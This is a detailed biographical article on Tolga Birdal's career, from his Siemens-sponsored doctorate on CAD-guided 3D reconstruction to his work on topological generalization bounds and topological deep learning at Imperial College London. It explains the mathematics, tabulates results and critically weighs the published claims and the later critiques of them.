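# Tolga Birdal's career, from 3D computer vision to the theory of deep learning

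## Start-ups, Siemens and the doctorate in Munich, 2004–2018

Tolga Birdal is a computer scientist at Imperial College London. He works on 3D computer vision, which recovers the shapes and positions of objects from camera and scanner data, and on the theory of deep learning, mainly why neural networks succeed on new data. He began his vision work in industry and co-founded two companies before starting a doctorate sponsored by the engineering group Siemens.

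Most of the dates below come from Birdal's Imperial College London staff profile, *Dr Tolga Birdal*. The start date of his Imperial post comes from his CV.

| Years | Post or degree | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | Bachelor's degree in electronics engineering | Sabancı University, Istanbul |
| 2008–2011 | Co-founder and chief technology officer | BeFunky, Portland |
| 2008–2011 | Master's degree in computational science and engineering | Technical University of Munich (TUM) |
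| 2011–2014 | Co-founder and chief executive | Gravi, Istanbul |
| 2014–2018 | Doctorate, sponsored by Siemens | TUM |
| 2019–2021 | Postdoctoral research fellow | Stanford University |
| January–June 2022 | Research scientist | Hover, United States |
| Since 2022 | Assistant professor, now associate professor | Imperial College London |

### Some terms

A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever its beam hits, and each measurement gives one 3D point on a surface. Together these points form a point cloud, which has no labels to show which points lie on a machine part and which on the floor behind it. A CAD model is a digital design of an object that gives its intended 3D shape. The pose of an object or a scanner is its position and orientation in space, each described by three numbers.

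The remaining terms come from machine learning. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers step by step until the formula's answers on a set of examples come close to the right ones. The training loss measures how wrong the answers on those examples still are. A network with a low training loss may still do badly on new data, since a large network can memorize its examples. Users need generalization, a trained model's ability to do well on data from outside its training set. The generalization gap is the difference between the error on new data and the error on the training data. A network that gets 2% of its training images wrong and 10% of new ones has a gap of eight percentage points. Birdal's Munich work was mostly geometry and used these ideas only towards the end.

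### BeFunky and Gravi

Birdal wrote factory software before he graduated. According to his home page, *Tolga Birdal*, he built systems for barcode reading, text recognition and robot control at Vistek Isra Vision in 2007 and 2008. While still a student at Sabancı, he co-founded BeFunky, whose website applies cartoon, painting and other effects to users' photographs with one click. He gives his title there as chief engineer on his home page and chief technology officer in his CV. According to Birdal, Tiny Capital bought BeFunky in 2022 for more than $19 million, eleven years after he left the post.

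Birdal and other engineers founded Gravi in 2010, with support from the Turkish government, and he ran it from February 2011 to July 2014. Much of its work was for shows and advertising. One system, for a Coca-Cola advertising tent, used more than 50 cameras to produce the frozen-moment effect familiar from *The Matrix*. Another projected images onto a floor and changed them as visitors moved. Gravi also made a projected, interactive portrait of Istanbul for the city's first design biennial.

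Birdal worked on his master's degree while at BeFunky. His thesis used Microsoft's Kinect, a cheap camera that records depth as well as colour, to track surfaces that bend and stretch. Slobodan Ilic, who later supervised his doctorate, co-wrote a 2012 workshop paper on the same subject.

### The doctorate and its reconstruction pipeline

Birdal started at TUM in October 2014 as a doctoral candidate (*Doktorand*) at Siemens. Ilic worked at both TUM and Siemens. According to the TUM library's record, Birdal submitted the thesis on 12 October 2018 and defended it on 19 December. In the thesis, *Geometric Methods for 3D Reconstruction from Large Point Clouds*, Birdal (2018) traces the roots of the work to Gravi.

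The central problem is inspection, in which a manufacturer checks where a finished part differs from its CAD model. This is difficult for a gas turbine casing, which is metres across, hard to move and surrounded by other equipment. In his 2016 talk *Reconstruction via Detection*, Birdal said that one laser scan of the turbine takes about 30 minutes and contains 10 to 100 million points. Each scan covers only the surfaces in the scanner's line of sight, so an inspector has to take several from different places and fit them together.

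KinectFusion, the best-known earlier method, tracks a depth camera through a continuous sequence of overlapping frames, so it cannot work from a handful of half-hour scans. Methods for unordered scans typically compare every pair, which takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons for $N$ scans, or 190 for 20 scans. These methods also fail easily when things in the background move between scans, because no single shift and rotation can then align two whole scans.

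In *CAD Priors for Accurate and Flexible Instance Reconstruction*, presented at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2017, Birdal and Ilic proposed comparing each scan with the CAD model rather than with every other scan. A hundred scans then need 100 comparisons instead of 4,950.

The software first cleans up the CAD model, removing inner surfaces that no scanner could reach and spreading sample points evenly over the rest. It then finds the model's pose relative to the scanner, $T$, in each scan. The inverse, $T^{-1}$, gives the scanner's pose relative to the object and maps the scan's points into the CAD model's coordinate frame, which all the scans then share. The software keeps the points close to the model's surface and discards the others, such as those from the floor and neighbouring machines.

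This alignment is only rough, because the real part does not match the drawing. So the pipeline now discards the CAD model and adjusts the poses of all the scans together. It has already worked out which scans overlap, by dividing the model into small cubes and listing the scans with points in each cube. It then minimizes

$$E(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M)=\sum_{h,k} A(h,k)\sum_i \rho\left(\lVert d(\theta_h\circ p_i,\ \theta_k\circ q_i)\rVert^2\right)$$

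Here $\theta_h$ is the pose of scan $h$, and $A(h,k)$ is 1 if scans $h$ and $k$ overlap and 0 otherwise. The points $p_i$ and $q_i$ are nearest neighbours in the two scans, $d$ is the distance from one point to the flat patch of surface around the other, and $\rho$ limits the influence of stray points. Only the poses change, so the measured points keep their positions within each scan.

The method is usable for inspection because it discards the CAD model. A fit that kept using the model would pull the result towards it and hide some of the deviations the inspector is looking for. These were large on the turbine, whose CAD model was 3.4 cm off the reference measurements.

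### Point pair features

All of this depends on finding the CAD model in a scan without colour, when part of the object is hidden and millions of points belong to something else. The detector builds on a method that Drost, Ulrich, Navab and Ilic published in 2010.

Take two points on a surface. Each has a normal, the direction that points straight out of the surface there. Write $d$ for the line from one point to the other and $n_1$, $n_2$ for the normals. The point pair feature is then

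$$f=\left(\lVert d\rVert,\ \angle(n_1,d),\ \angle(n_2,d),\ \angle(n_1,n_2)\right)$$

that is, one distance and three angles. None of the four numbers changes when the object moves or turns, so a pair of points on the CAD model and the same pair in a scan give the same feature, apart from noise. Before any scanning starts, the software computes the feature for pairs of sample points all over the model, rounds the numbers, and files each pair in a table under its rounded feature.

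At run time the software picks a reference point in the scan, pairs it with the other sample points and looks up each pair in the table. If the reference point is on the object and corresponds to the model point $m$, placing $m$ on it fixes the position, and aligning the two normals fixes two of the three rotations. Only the angle $\alpha$ of rotation about the normal remains unknown. Each match is therefore a vote for one combination of $m$ and $\alpha$, so the software can tally votes on a two-dimensional grid instead of searching over all six numbers of the pose. Votes from pairs on the object collect in one cell, while votes from pairs that involve clutter are scattered across the grid.

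Rounding is the weak spot. In one set of experiments Birdal used bins eight degrees wide. A true angle of 39.5 degrees and a noisy reading of 40.5 then fall on either side of a boundary, and the match disappears. Birdal and Ilic's 2017 version looks up each scan pair in $K$ bins and splits its vote among them, so that a model pair in bin $k$ gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{N_k}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of model pairs in that bin. The second factor matters for flat surfaces. Any two points on a plane have parallel normals at right angles to the line between them, so a big flat panel fills the same bins with great numbers of pairs that say almost nothing about pose. Dividing by $N_k$ makes each of them count for little.

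A scan typically yields between 400 and 1,000 candidate poses, and grouping similar ones leaves about 50. A single false detection can ruin a reconstruction, so the software checks each remaining candidate. It fits the model to the scan at that pose, measures the share of model points that have a scan point close by, and checks that the surfaces face the same way. On a public set of 50 cluttered laser scans, these checks rejected every false detection and a few true ones.

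### Measured accuracy

Birdal and Ilic ran a controlled test on four toys, 15 to 30 cm across, 3D-printed from known CAD models. Their method was given at most ten scans of each toy, in shuffled order. They compared it with KinectFusion, SDF-2-SDF by Slavcheva and colleagues, and a method by Kehl and colleagues that also uses colour, all of which were given the full sequence of 100 frames in the right order.

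| Mean error in millimetres | Leopard | Teddy | Bunny | Tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinectFusion | 1.785 | 0.998 | 0.664 | 1.390 |
| Kehl and colleagues | 1.018 | 1.028 | 0.838 | 1.573 |
| SDF-2-SDF | 0.652 | 0.910 | 0.541 | 0.466 |
| Birdal and Ilic, true CAD model | 0.481 | 0.517 | 0.415 | 0.451 |
| Birdal and Ilic, rough KinectFusion model as guide | 0.536 | 0.519 | 0.502 | 0.468 |
| Birdal and Ilic, true CAD model, cluttered scenes | 0.651 | 0.544 | 0.698 | 0.475 |

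Birdal and Ilic describe their method as two to four times more accurate than conventional ones. That is roughly right for KinectFusion and for Kehl and colleagues' method, but wrong for SDF-2-SDF, the strongest competitor, whose errors were between 1.03 and 1.76 times as large. Birdal also raised a question of fairness in the 2016 talk, since the method had perfect CAD models of the toys to work from. It still beat SDF-2-SDF on three toys and tied on the fourth when given a rough guide model, which largely resolves this concern. Most of the lead disappears in cluttered scenes, but the other methods could not run on those scenes at all, so their figures come from clean ones.

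The industrial tests are closer to the purpose. For reference measurements, Birdal and Ilic stuck markers on each object and computed the markers' positions from photographs (180 for the turbine). Ten scans of the turbine, in a volume of 125 cubic metres, gave a mean error of 2.5 mm. Eight scans of a smaller part named *Ventil* (German for valve) gave 2.2 mm, against 3.6 mm for the scanner maker's own software, which needed external markers. For the turbine, detection took 3.72 seconds, verification 0.54 and the joint refinement 126. The faster matching does little to shorten the refinement, which is by far the slowest step, but two minutes is short compared with half an hour per scan.

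According to Birdal, several factories later used the system to inspect turbines. The thesis also covers a faster way to check smaller parts on a production line. A fixed set of cameras measured a part in about 83 seconds, while a coordinate measuring machine, the industry's standard instrument, took 45 minutes.

"What gives our methods their power is also what curses them: Geometry," Birdal writes in the thesis's conclusion. The detector needs objects with a rich shape, and it fails on symmetric ones because several poses fit them equally well. If the pipeline misses an object in a scan, it cannot recover it and has to leave that scan out, which is tolerable with many scans but less so with eight. The thesis offers ways to estimate the uncertainty of a set of poses, but Birdal leaves open how to do this for the final refinement on full laser scans.

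### The 2016 award and interview

The European Machine Vision Association (EMVA), a trade body, gave Birdal its Young Professional Award for the reconstruction method. EMVA (2016) announced the award on 11 June 2016, when Birdal was a doctoral candidate, over a year before the ICCV paper and more than two years before he submitted his thesis. Accounts often get this order wrong; Imperial College London's profile, for example, states that Birdal received the award "with this thesis". On an old TUM page, *Tolga Birdal*, Birdal correctly describes the prize as being for "a part of my PhD work".

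The trade magazine Imaging and Machine Vision Europe interviewed the winner that September. In the article, *Tolga Birdal*, he says that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had used a CAD model to guide reconstruction before. The ICCV paper lists earlier uses of CAD models and claims only to be the first to reconstruct particular objects amid clutter and occlusion without a separate segmentation step.

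The magazine also asked how Europe could improve the ties between universities and industry. Birdal called them comparatively strong already, especially in Germany, but said the two sides want different things. Researchers try to beat the best published result, which may itself be far from good enough, and they prefer problems close to consumer products. Companies have controlled environments and very specific requirements, and they want accurate, repeatable results. Turning research into something a company can use takes a lot of engineering. He thought companies should trust universities with more projects, give them data and equipment, and explain their priorities, while academics should pay less attention to trends. His only example was his own project, a favourable case because one company was both sponsor and user.

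Asked about his plans, Birdal said he might bring the breakthroughs then under way in artificial intelligence into computer vision. By 2018 he had done so with PPFNet, published with Haowen Deng and Ilic. This neural network takes point pair features as part of its input and learns to recognize matching patches in two point clouds. Its successor, PPF-FoldNet, learns without labelled matches, and it continued to outperform other methods when the test scans were arbitrarily rotated. The thesis includes both networks and a chapter on Bayesian pose estimation that draws on work with Umut Şimşekli, later Birdal's co-author on generalization.

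## Stanford and the turn to generalization theory

Birdal spent his Stanford fellowship, from 2019 to 2021, in Leonidas Guibas's Geometric Computing Group. According to his CV, he taught a course there on non-Euclidean methods in machine learning, which handle quantities such as rotations that cannot be added and averaged like ordinary numbers.

Most of Birdal's papers from these years are about 3D vision. The clearest exception is a theory of why neural networks generalize, which he published with three co-authors at the end of 2021. He had been writing papers with one of them, Umut Şimşekli, since 2015, and those papers partly explain how a specialist in laser scans came to study neural network training.

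### Barcodes, poses and matches

Şimşekli and Birdal's first joint paper, *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Robust Decoding of Linear Barcodes*, treated barcode reading as a problem of probability. Birdal had already worked on barcodes in industry. Şimşekli was then at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul and later moved to Paris. The two still write together. The *Publications* page of Birdal's present research group, CIRCLE Group, lists a joint paper from 2026 on how compressing networks affects their resistance to attack.

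Their second paper took up a problem from 3D reconstruction. Suppose someone has taken 30 photographs of a castle. Software can estimate the relative pose of any two cameras whose pictures overlap, but each estimate contains some error, so a chain of estimates that goes round a loop does not end exactly where it began. The task, called synchronization, is to find one absolute pose $M_i$ for every camera so that

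$$M_{ij}\approx M_jM_i^{-1}$$

for all the measured relative poses $M_{ij}$ at once.

In *Bayesian Pose Graph Optimization via Bingham Distributions and Tempered Geodesic MCMC* (2018), Birdal, Şimşekli and colleagues set out to estimate both a set of poses and how certain that estimate is. They gave every possible set of poses $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta U(x)}$, where $U(x)$ is large when the poses disagree with the measurements. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how much more probable good solutions are than bad ones. A solution whose $U$ is 1 lower than another's is about 2.7 times as probable at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 times as probable at $\beta=10$.

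Their algorithm uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), moving at random through the possible poses and visiting each region in proportion to its probability. With a very large $\beta$ it settles near a single good solution, and with a smaller $\beta$ it collects a range of plausible solutions. It describes each rotation by four numbers whose squares add up to 1, so rotations are points on a sphere in four dimensions. A straight step would leave the sphere, so the algorithm moves along geodesics, the shortest paths on the surface.

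In the experiments, Birdal and his co-authors first ran the algorithm as an optimizer for more than 400 steps, then lowered $\beta$ to about 1,000 and drew 40 samples. They built a 3D reconstruction from each sample and coloured every point by how much it moved between reconstructions. Distant structures and stray points stood out as uncertain.

The sampler's uncertainty estimates are a better reason to use it than its accuracy, which improved only slightly on earlier methods. On six sets of photographs with known camera poses, its mean rotation error was 0.227 degrees, against 0.230 for the two closest competitors. A direct method called EIG-SE(3) was more accurate than the sampler on five of the six sets, but its error on a difficult castle sequence raised its average to 0.365.

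In *Probabilistic Permutation Synchronization using the Riemannian Structure of the Birkhoff Polytope* (2019), Birdal and Şimşekli applied the same idea to matching distinctive points between images. A table of zeros and ones can record a matching, with exactly one 1 in each row and column. An algorithm cannot move gradually from one such table to another, so they allowed fractions, as long as every row and column still sums to 1. The permitted tables form a many-sided solid, the Birkhoff polytope, with the tables of zeros and ones at its corners. Random steps through this solid yield a confidence value for each match. The paper was a finalist for the best paper award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

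### Rotations with more than one right answer

At Stanford, Birdal returned to symmetric objects, on which his doctoral detector had failed. *Synchronizing Probability Measures on Rotations via Optimal Transport* (Birdal, Arbel and colleagues, 2020) uses a plain coffee mug as its example. When the handle is hidden, the mug looks the same from every side, so any single estimate of its rotation is arbitrary. Earlier synchronization methods took one relative rotation for each pair of cameras, whereas the paper's method takes a probability distribution over several candidates and returns a distribution for each camera.

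The algorithm represents each camera's distribution as a set of weighted sample rotations, called particles. It computes the relative rotations implied by the particles of two cameras and compares them with the observed candidates using optimal transport, which measures how far one set of weights must move to turn into the other. It then shifts every particle slightly along the sphere of rotations to reduce the mismatch, and repeats.

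The main test on real images used flat square markers, for which a single view often allows two poses. With two particles per camera, the method reached a minimum error of 7 degrees, about as good as methods built specifically for that problem. On the six photograph sets from 2018, where each camera has only one right answer, its average error was 0.291 degrees, worse than the earlier sampler's, though it started from random guesses and did not use the cameras' positions. A more awkward limitation is that the user has to supply the true distribution for the first camera, which is seldom available when the rotations are ambiguous.

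### How sampling resembles training

Leaving out momentum and the curvature of the sphere, a step of such a sampler has the form

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-h\,\nabla U(x_k)+\sqrt{2h/\beta}\;\xi_k$$

The second term moves downhill on $U$ by a small amount set by $h$, and the third adds a random kick $\xi_k$. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network, has nearly the same form. At each step it estimates the slope of the training loss $L$ from a small random batch of examples, and so makes an error $\varepsilon_k$:

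$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\,\nabla L(w_k)+\eta\,\varepsilon_k$$

Here $w$ holds the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. In both cases a point moves downhill through a space with many valleys while noise perturbs it. The sampler's designer chooses the noise, whereas SGD's noise comes from the batches and grows as they shrink. SGD's noise can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large jumps occasionally occur.

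Birdal and colleagues discussed the link between sampling and optimization in 2018, citing proofs that noisy methods eventually get near the best solution even when there are many poor local minima. This line of work may have led Birdal to generalization, though that is an inference from the publication record, not his own account. Şimşekli's separate research connects more directly to generalization. He had studied the heavy-tailed noise of SGD, and in 2020 he proved, with Sener, Deligiannidis and Erdogdu, a bound on the generalization gap that depends on the fractal dimension of the training path.

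### The shape of a training path

A network with a million weights is a point in a million-dimensional space, and training moves that point. In *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021) collect all the positions it passes through into a set, $\mathcal W$, ignoring their order. This set may have a much lower dimension than the space around it. A smooth curve has dimension 1 however many weights there are, while the jagged path of Brownian motion, the random motion of a particle in a liquid, has dimension 2. Heavy-tailed noise lowers the dimension because the path stays in one cluster for a while, makes a big jump, and then forms another cluster.

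They measure this dimension with persistent homology, which joins points at growing distances and records which connected pieces, loops and holes last. The 2021 paper uses only the connected pieces. At first every point is a piece by itself, and as the joining distance grows, pieces merge until one remains. The distances at which they merge are also the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. For a finite sample $W$ of the path, let

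$$E_\alpha(W)=\sum_{e}|e|^\alpha$$

where $|e|$ is the length of link $e$. With $\alpha=1$ this is simply the total connection length. The PH dimension is the smallest exponent that keeps the sum under control:

$$\dim_{\mathrm{PH}}\mathcal W=\inf\{\alpha:\ E_\alpha(W)\le C\ \text{for some } C \text{ and every finite } W\subset\mathcal W\}$$

A square with sides of length 1 shows why this works. If $n$ points are spread evenly over it, the tree has about $n$ links, each about $n^{-1/2}$ long, so $E_\alpha$ is roughly $n^{1-\alpha/2}$. As points are added, this sum grows without limit for any $\alpha$ below 2 but stops growing at $\alpha=2$, so the dimension is 2.

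The same reasoning gives a practical estimate. In a set of dimension $d$, the total connection length grows as $n^m$ with $m=1-1/d$, and therefore

$$d=\frac{1}{1-m}$$

The program picks random samples of increasing size from the path, computes the total length for each, and fits a straight line to the logarithms. The slope of that line is $m$. If four times as many points double the total length, $m$ is 0.5 and the dimension is 2. If they triple it, $m$ is about 0.8 and the dimension about 5. On artificial random paths of known dimension, the estimates were close to the true values but slightly too high.

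### The 2021 bound and its assumptions

For a training set of $N$ examples, when $N$ is large enough, the generalization gap at every point of the path is at most

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim_{\mathrm{PH}}\mathcal W+1)\log^2(NL^2)}{N}+\frac{\log(7M/\gamma)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\gamma$. The proof takes the 2020 bound, which uses another fractal dimension, the box dimension, and substitutes PH dimension. Earlier mathematicians had shown that the two are equal for any bounded set. The substitution makes the quantity easier to compute and removes several conditions that the 2020 work had placed on the path and on the noise.

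Three assumptions remain: the loss never exceeds $B$, it changes by at most $L$ times the distance the weights move, and the path does not depend too strongly on the training data. The constant $M$ limits this dependence, with $M=1$ meaning none. The last assumption is hard to accept without evidence, since training is meant to make the weights depend on the data.

The bound depends heavily on the dimension. In an illustrative case with 50,000 examples, $B=L=1$ and the $M$ term left out, a dimension of 3 gives a bound of 0.19, or a gap of at most 19 percentage points. A dimension of one million, as if the path filled the whole space of weights, would give a bound of about 97, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1.

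### Experiments and the regularizer

Birdal and colleagues trained four kinds of image classifier on standard datasets, using various learning rates and batch sizes. They estimated the dimension from the last 200 positions of each path, or the last 1,000 for AlexNet, the largest network. A lower dimension generally went with a smaller gap for SGD and two other optimizers.

They measured the agreement with the Kendall coefficient, which runs from 1, when two rankings agree on every pair of networks, to −1, when they disagree on every pair. For AlexNet it was 0.933, 0.357 and 0.733 at batch sizes of 64, 100 and 128, so the strength of the relation varied a good deal even within one experiment. A coefficient of 0.357 means the rankings agreed on about two pairs in three.

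If a low dimension causes good generalization, then pushing the dimension down should help. The paper tests this with a regularizer, an extra term in the training loss:

$$\mathcal L_\lambda=\mathcal L+\lambda\dim_{\mathrm{PH}}\mathcal W$$

Here $\mathcal W$ is a sliding window of recent positions, for example the latest 50. The dimension estimate is differentiable with respect to the current weights, so ordinary training can reduce it. On LeNet-5, a small network, the regularizer with $\lambda=1$ raised test accuracy, especially where training without it performed poorly. It reduced the estimated dimension from 3.21 to 3.13 at the lowest learning rate listed and from 4.2 to 3.75 at the highest, 0.01.

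In the paper as printed, the largest reduction came at the one learning rate where the change in accuracy was not statistically significant. But the paper gives two different ranges for the learning rates, so the two results may not be for the same rate. Birdal and his co-authors call the experiment a proof of concept, and a test on one small network cannot establish whether the dimension is a cause.

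### The learning-rate objection

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues ran harder tests of the measure in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024). Some of them worked at Imperial, and they thank Birdal for discussions. They also tested a version that Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Şimşekli proposed in 2023. This version measures the distance between two positions by how much the network's losses on the training examples differ, instead of how far the weights have moved.

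They trained networks with six learning rates and six batch sizes, and at first mostly reproduced the earlier correlations. For image classifiers, the Kendall coefficient between PH dimension and the gap reached at most 0.71. But the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training, correlated more strongly with the gap, with coefficients between −0.84 and −0.91. A higher learning rate changes both the spacing of points along the path and how well the network generalizes, so PH dimension and the gap could be correlated without either affecting the other.

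Tan and colleagues then controlled for the learning rate. For a five-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the correlation with the original dimension disappeared at five of the six batch sizes. It was more robust in a seven-layer network. In a further test on MNIST, 20 of 24 comparisons found no significant relation between dimension and gap after accounting for the learning rate, though this does not prove that there is none.

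They think the loss-based version may be the better measure, because the learning rate accounts for fewer of its correlations. Their results on California house prices are evidence against this. In the five-layer network, correlations remained at four batch sizes, but they were negative, between −0.49 and −0.67. Higher dimension therefore went with a smaller gap, the opposite of what the theory suggests.

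Another experiment was harder to dispute on statistical grounds. Tan and colleagues trained networks on random labels before training them on the real ones, which makes them generalize poorly. In two of the cases they highlight, both versions of PH dimension were lower for these networks, wrongly ranking them as better. On AlexNet, both versions ranked the networks correctly. When they varied the width of a network instead, neither version tracked the generalization gap.

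These findings undermine the use of PH dimension to choose between networks without test data, one of the purposes for which the 2021 paper proposed it. They do not refute the theorem, which sets an upper limit on the gap and does not require the gap to rise and fall with the dimension. Tan and colleagues suspect that the term for dependence between the data and the path sometimes dominates the limit.

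### Bounds for real training runs

The 2021 theory is also weak because it treats training as a continuous path, while a computer trains in a finite number of separate steps. Any finite set of points has a PH dimension of zero, so the quantity the experiments estimated was, strictly speaking, zero in every run.

Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, with Birdal and Şimşekli among the authors, removed this problem by dropping the dimension. Their first bound uses the total connection length $E_1$ itself, which is perfectly well defined for a finite set. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, the gap along the path is at most

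$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1+KE_1)}{N}}+\frac{2B}{\sqrt N}+3B\sqrt{\frac{I+\log(1/\zeta)}{2N}},\qquad K=\frac{4L\sqrt N}{B}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the training data and the path, a measure of how much one reveals about the other.

A second bound uses magnitude, which can be read as the effective number of distinct points in a set. Two points a distance $t$ apart have magnitude $2/(1+e^{-t})$, which is 1 when they coincide and approaches 2 as they separate. In larger sets, some points can receive negative weights in this count. The bound uses positive magnitude, which leaves out the negative weights.

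The experiments covered larger and more modern networks than before, mostly trained with the Adam optimizer. The table lists Kendall correlation coefficients with the generalization gap, all computed using the loss-based distance.

| Network and data | PH dimension | Total connection length | Positive magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (image transformer), CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Swin (image transformer), CIFAR-100 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
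| GraphSAGE (graph network), MNIST | −0.35 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| GatedGCN (graph network), MNIST | −0.06 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The new measures outperformed PH dimension in every row of the table, and PH dimension failed altogether on the graph networks. The optimizer may explain part of the difference, since PH dimension did well again in a comparison that used SGD.

The bound only partly explains this success, because the total length enters only through a logarithm. With $B=L=1$ and 50,000 examples, increasing the length from 10 to 100 raises the first term from 0.038 to 0.043. The mutual information could matter much more, but Andreeva and colleagues know of no way to compute it for a real network, so they cannot yet use the bound to certify that a particular gap is small.

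Their main experiments also don't resolve the learning-rate objection. They report correlations among networks that differ only in learning rate, or only in batch size, and average the two. When only the learning rate varies, it can still be the cause of changes in both the shape of the path and the gap. The coefficients for batch size are more encouraging, because PH dimension had often done worst on that comparison. For ViT, PH dimension scored −0.67 and total connection length scored 0.67.

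## The post and research group at Imperial College London

After Stanford, Birdal returned to industry for five months in 2022 as a research scientist at Hover, which builds 3D models of houses from phone photographs. According to CIRCLE Group's *News*, he joined Imperial's Department of Computing that July as an assistant professor (lecturer). Imperial promoted him to Associate Professor in Computer Vision and Machine Learning from 1 September 2026. Older pages still give his earlier title, including the page for his talk *Complexes, Sheaves, Topological Deep Learning and All that Jazz*.

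### The CIRCLE group

Birdal leads a research group, CIRCLE, whose stated aim is to "make machines see and perceive the world". It works on 3D vision, topological deep learning, learning theory, quantum computer vision and biochemistry. The learning theory work includes mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what computations happen inside a trained network. The quantum work uses machines that search for the best setting of many yes-or-no variables, for example to sort data into equal-sized groups. In biochemistry, the group wants to design molecules and proteins. In *Research*, CIRCLE names cognitive science and brain modelling as its next subjects.

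CIRCLE has more than eight PhD students and more than five postdocs, according to *PostDoc Positions in Topological Deep Learning for AI4Science*, its advertisement for posts starting in 2026. An older page by the group describes the work of six of these researchers.

| Member | Position | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simone Foti | Postdoc | How can a network generate 3D shapes and the textures on their surfaces? |
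| Zhengdi Yu | PhD student | How can software recover the movement of hands and bodies in 3D? |
| Yiming Huang | PhD student | How can networks learn from relations among groups of items? |
| Caner Korkmaz | PhD student | What determines the generalization gap, and how can topology help deep learning? |
| Melih Barsbey | Postdoc | Can a network be both easy to compress and hard to fool? |
| Lucas Prieto | PhD student | Which interpretable features form inside networks, and how do they relate to generalization? |

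### Current vision work

Vision remains a large part of the group's output. *Dyn-HaMR*, which Yu and Birdal published with Stefanos Zafeiriou in 2025, is about recovering the 3D motion of two interacting hands from a video taken by a moving camera. It was a highlight paper at CVPR. The moving camera is a problem because a hand that drifts left in the picture may really be moving left, or the camera may be turning right. If $C_t$ is the camera's pose in the room at time $t$ and $H_t$ is the hand's pose relative to the camera, the hand's pose in the room is

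$$C_tH_t$$

so an error in either one puts the hand in the wrong place. The hands also hide parts of each other.

Other recent papers on the CIRCLE Group list cover sign language and the handling of instruments in eye surgery. *Alignist* (2024) is closest to Birdal's earlier research. It estimates a distribution over an object's possible orientations, a problem he had worked on at Stanford, and uses CAD models, as his Munich work did.

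### Grants

In 2024, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, awarded Birdal a Future Leaders Fellowship. The fellowship is worth £1.55 million and lasts up to four years, according to Imperial College London's *Four Imperial academics awarded Future Leaders Fellowships*. UKRI's announcement, *68 new Future Leaders Fellows awarded £104 million in the eighth round*, lists Birdal but not the amount of his award or the title of his project.

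The project is called UNTOLD, short for Unifying Foundations for Topological Deep Learning. Its aim is to develop learning algorithms from algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shape and connection, and to release them as software. Imperial expects them to be useful in fields including self-driving cars, medical imaging and CAD. The funding also pays for PhD students and postdocs, who work on subjects from 3D scenes to proteins.

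Birdal's Imperial profile lists two more grants, without dates or amounts. He leads a Royal Society project on topological deep learning for drug discovery. He is also a co-investigator on GNOMON, a project funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI. GNOMON develops generative models for non-Euclidean spaces in vision and graphics. Generative models produce new examples that resemble their training data.

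### How topological deep learning works

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe write a paper together. A graph of co-authors has a point for each person and a link between any two who have published together, so it shows three links. It would look the same if each pair had written a separate paper and the three had never worked together. Splitting a three-way relation into pairs loses the fact that all three people worked on the same paper.

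Topological deep learning applies neural networks to data that keep such relations. Hajij, Zamzmi, Birdal and colleagues describe several kinds of structure for these data in *Topological Deep Learning* (2023). A hypergraph lists groups of any size. A simplicial complex must also contain every smaller group within each group, so the joint paper becomes a filled triangle with its three edges and three corners. This is natural for a surface made of triangles but less natural for co-authors, since Ana and Ben may never have written a paper without Chloe. A cell complex can treat a larger piece, such as the ring of six carbon atoms in benzene, as one item.

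Most of these networks work by message passing. Each item $x$ has a list of numbers, $h_x$, which the network updates in rounds:

$$h_x^{\text{new}}=\phi\Big(h_x,\ \sum_{y\in\mathcal N(x)}\psi(h_x,h_y)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal N(x)$ is the set of $x$'s neighbours, $\psi$ computes the message from each neighbour, and $\phi$ combines the messages with $x$'s old numbers. Training adjusts both functions. In a graph network, $x$ and $y$ are points. In a topological network they can also be edges, triangles or whole groups, so the joint paper has its own numbers and exchanges messages with its authors.

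This can change what a network is able to compute. Six people who each have two co-authors could form two separate triangles or one ring of six. If everyone starts with the same numbers, everyone receives the same two messages in every round in both cases, so an ordinary graph network gives the same output for both. A network with an item for each triangle can tell the cases apart, because it has two of these items in the first and none in the second.

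An ordinary graph network can also separate the two cases if each point has, as an extra input, the probability that a random walk starting there is back after three steps. This probability is 1/4 in a triangle and 0 in the ring of six. The practical question is therefore whether a topological network does better than a graph network with well-chosen inputs.

### The 2024 position paper

In *Position* (2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Papamarkou, Birdal and colleagues call topological deep learning "the new frontier for relational learning". They argue that many real systems contain group relations. Their other arguments concern shape. If data lie along a knot in three dimensions, a single-layer network cannot lay them out in a plane, so the shape of the data limits the choice of network. A sphere remains a sphere however finely its surface is divided into triangles,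 so a method should give the same answer for every division. Finally, some tasks, such as telling knots apart, depend only on properties that survive stretching and bending.

The examples that Papamarkou and colleagues find most compelling include victories in the D3R Grand Challenges (a drug-design competition) and forecasts of new coronavirus variants about two months ahead. However, they credit the D3R victories to persistent homology, while most of their paper is about networks that operate on higher-order data or have topological ideas built into their design, so the victories are weak evidence for topological networks.

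The paper's claims about applications also became stronger between versions. The first version, *Position Paper: Challenges and Opportunities in Topological Deep Learning*, appeared in February 2024. Its first open problem was that compelling applications "are needed". In the ICML version, they "have been developed" but are not widely used in the real world. The leading examples in the main text are the same in both versions.

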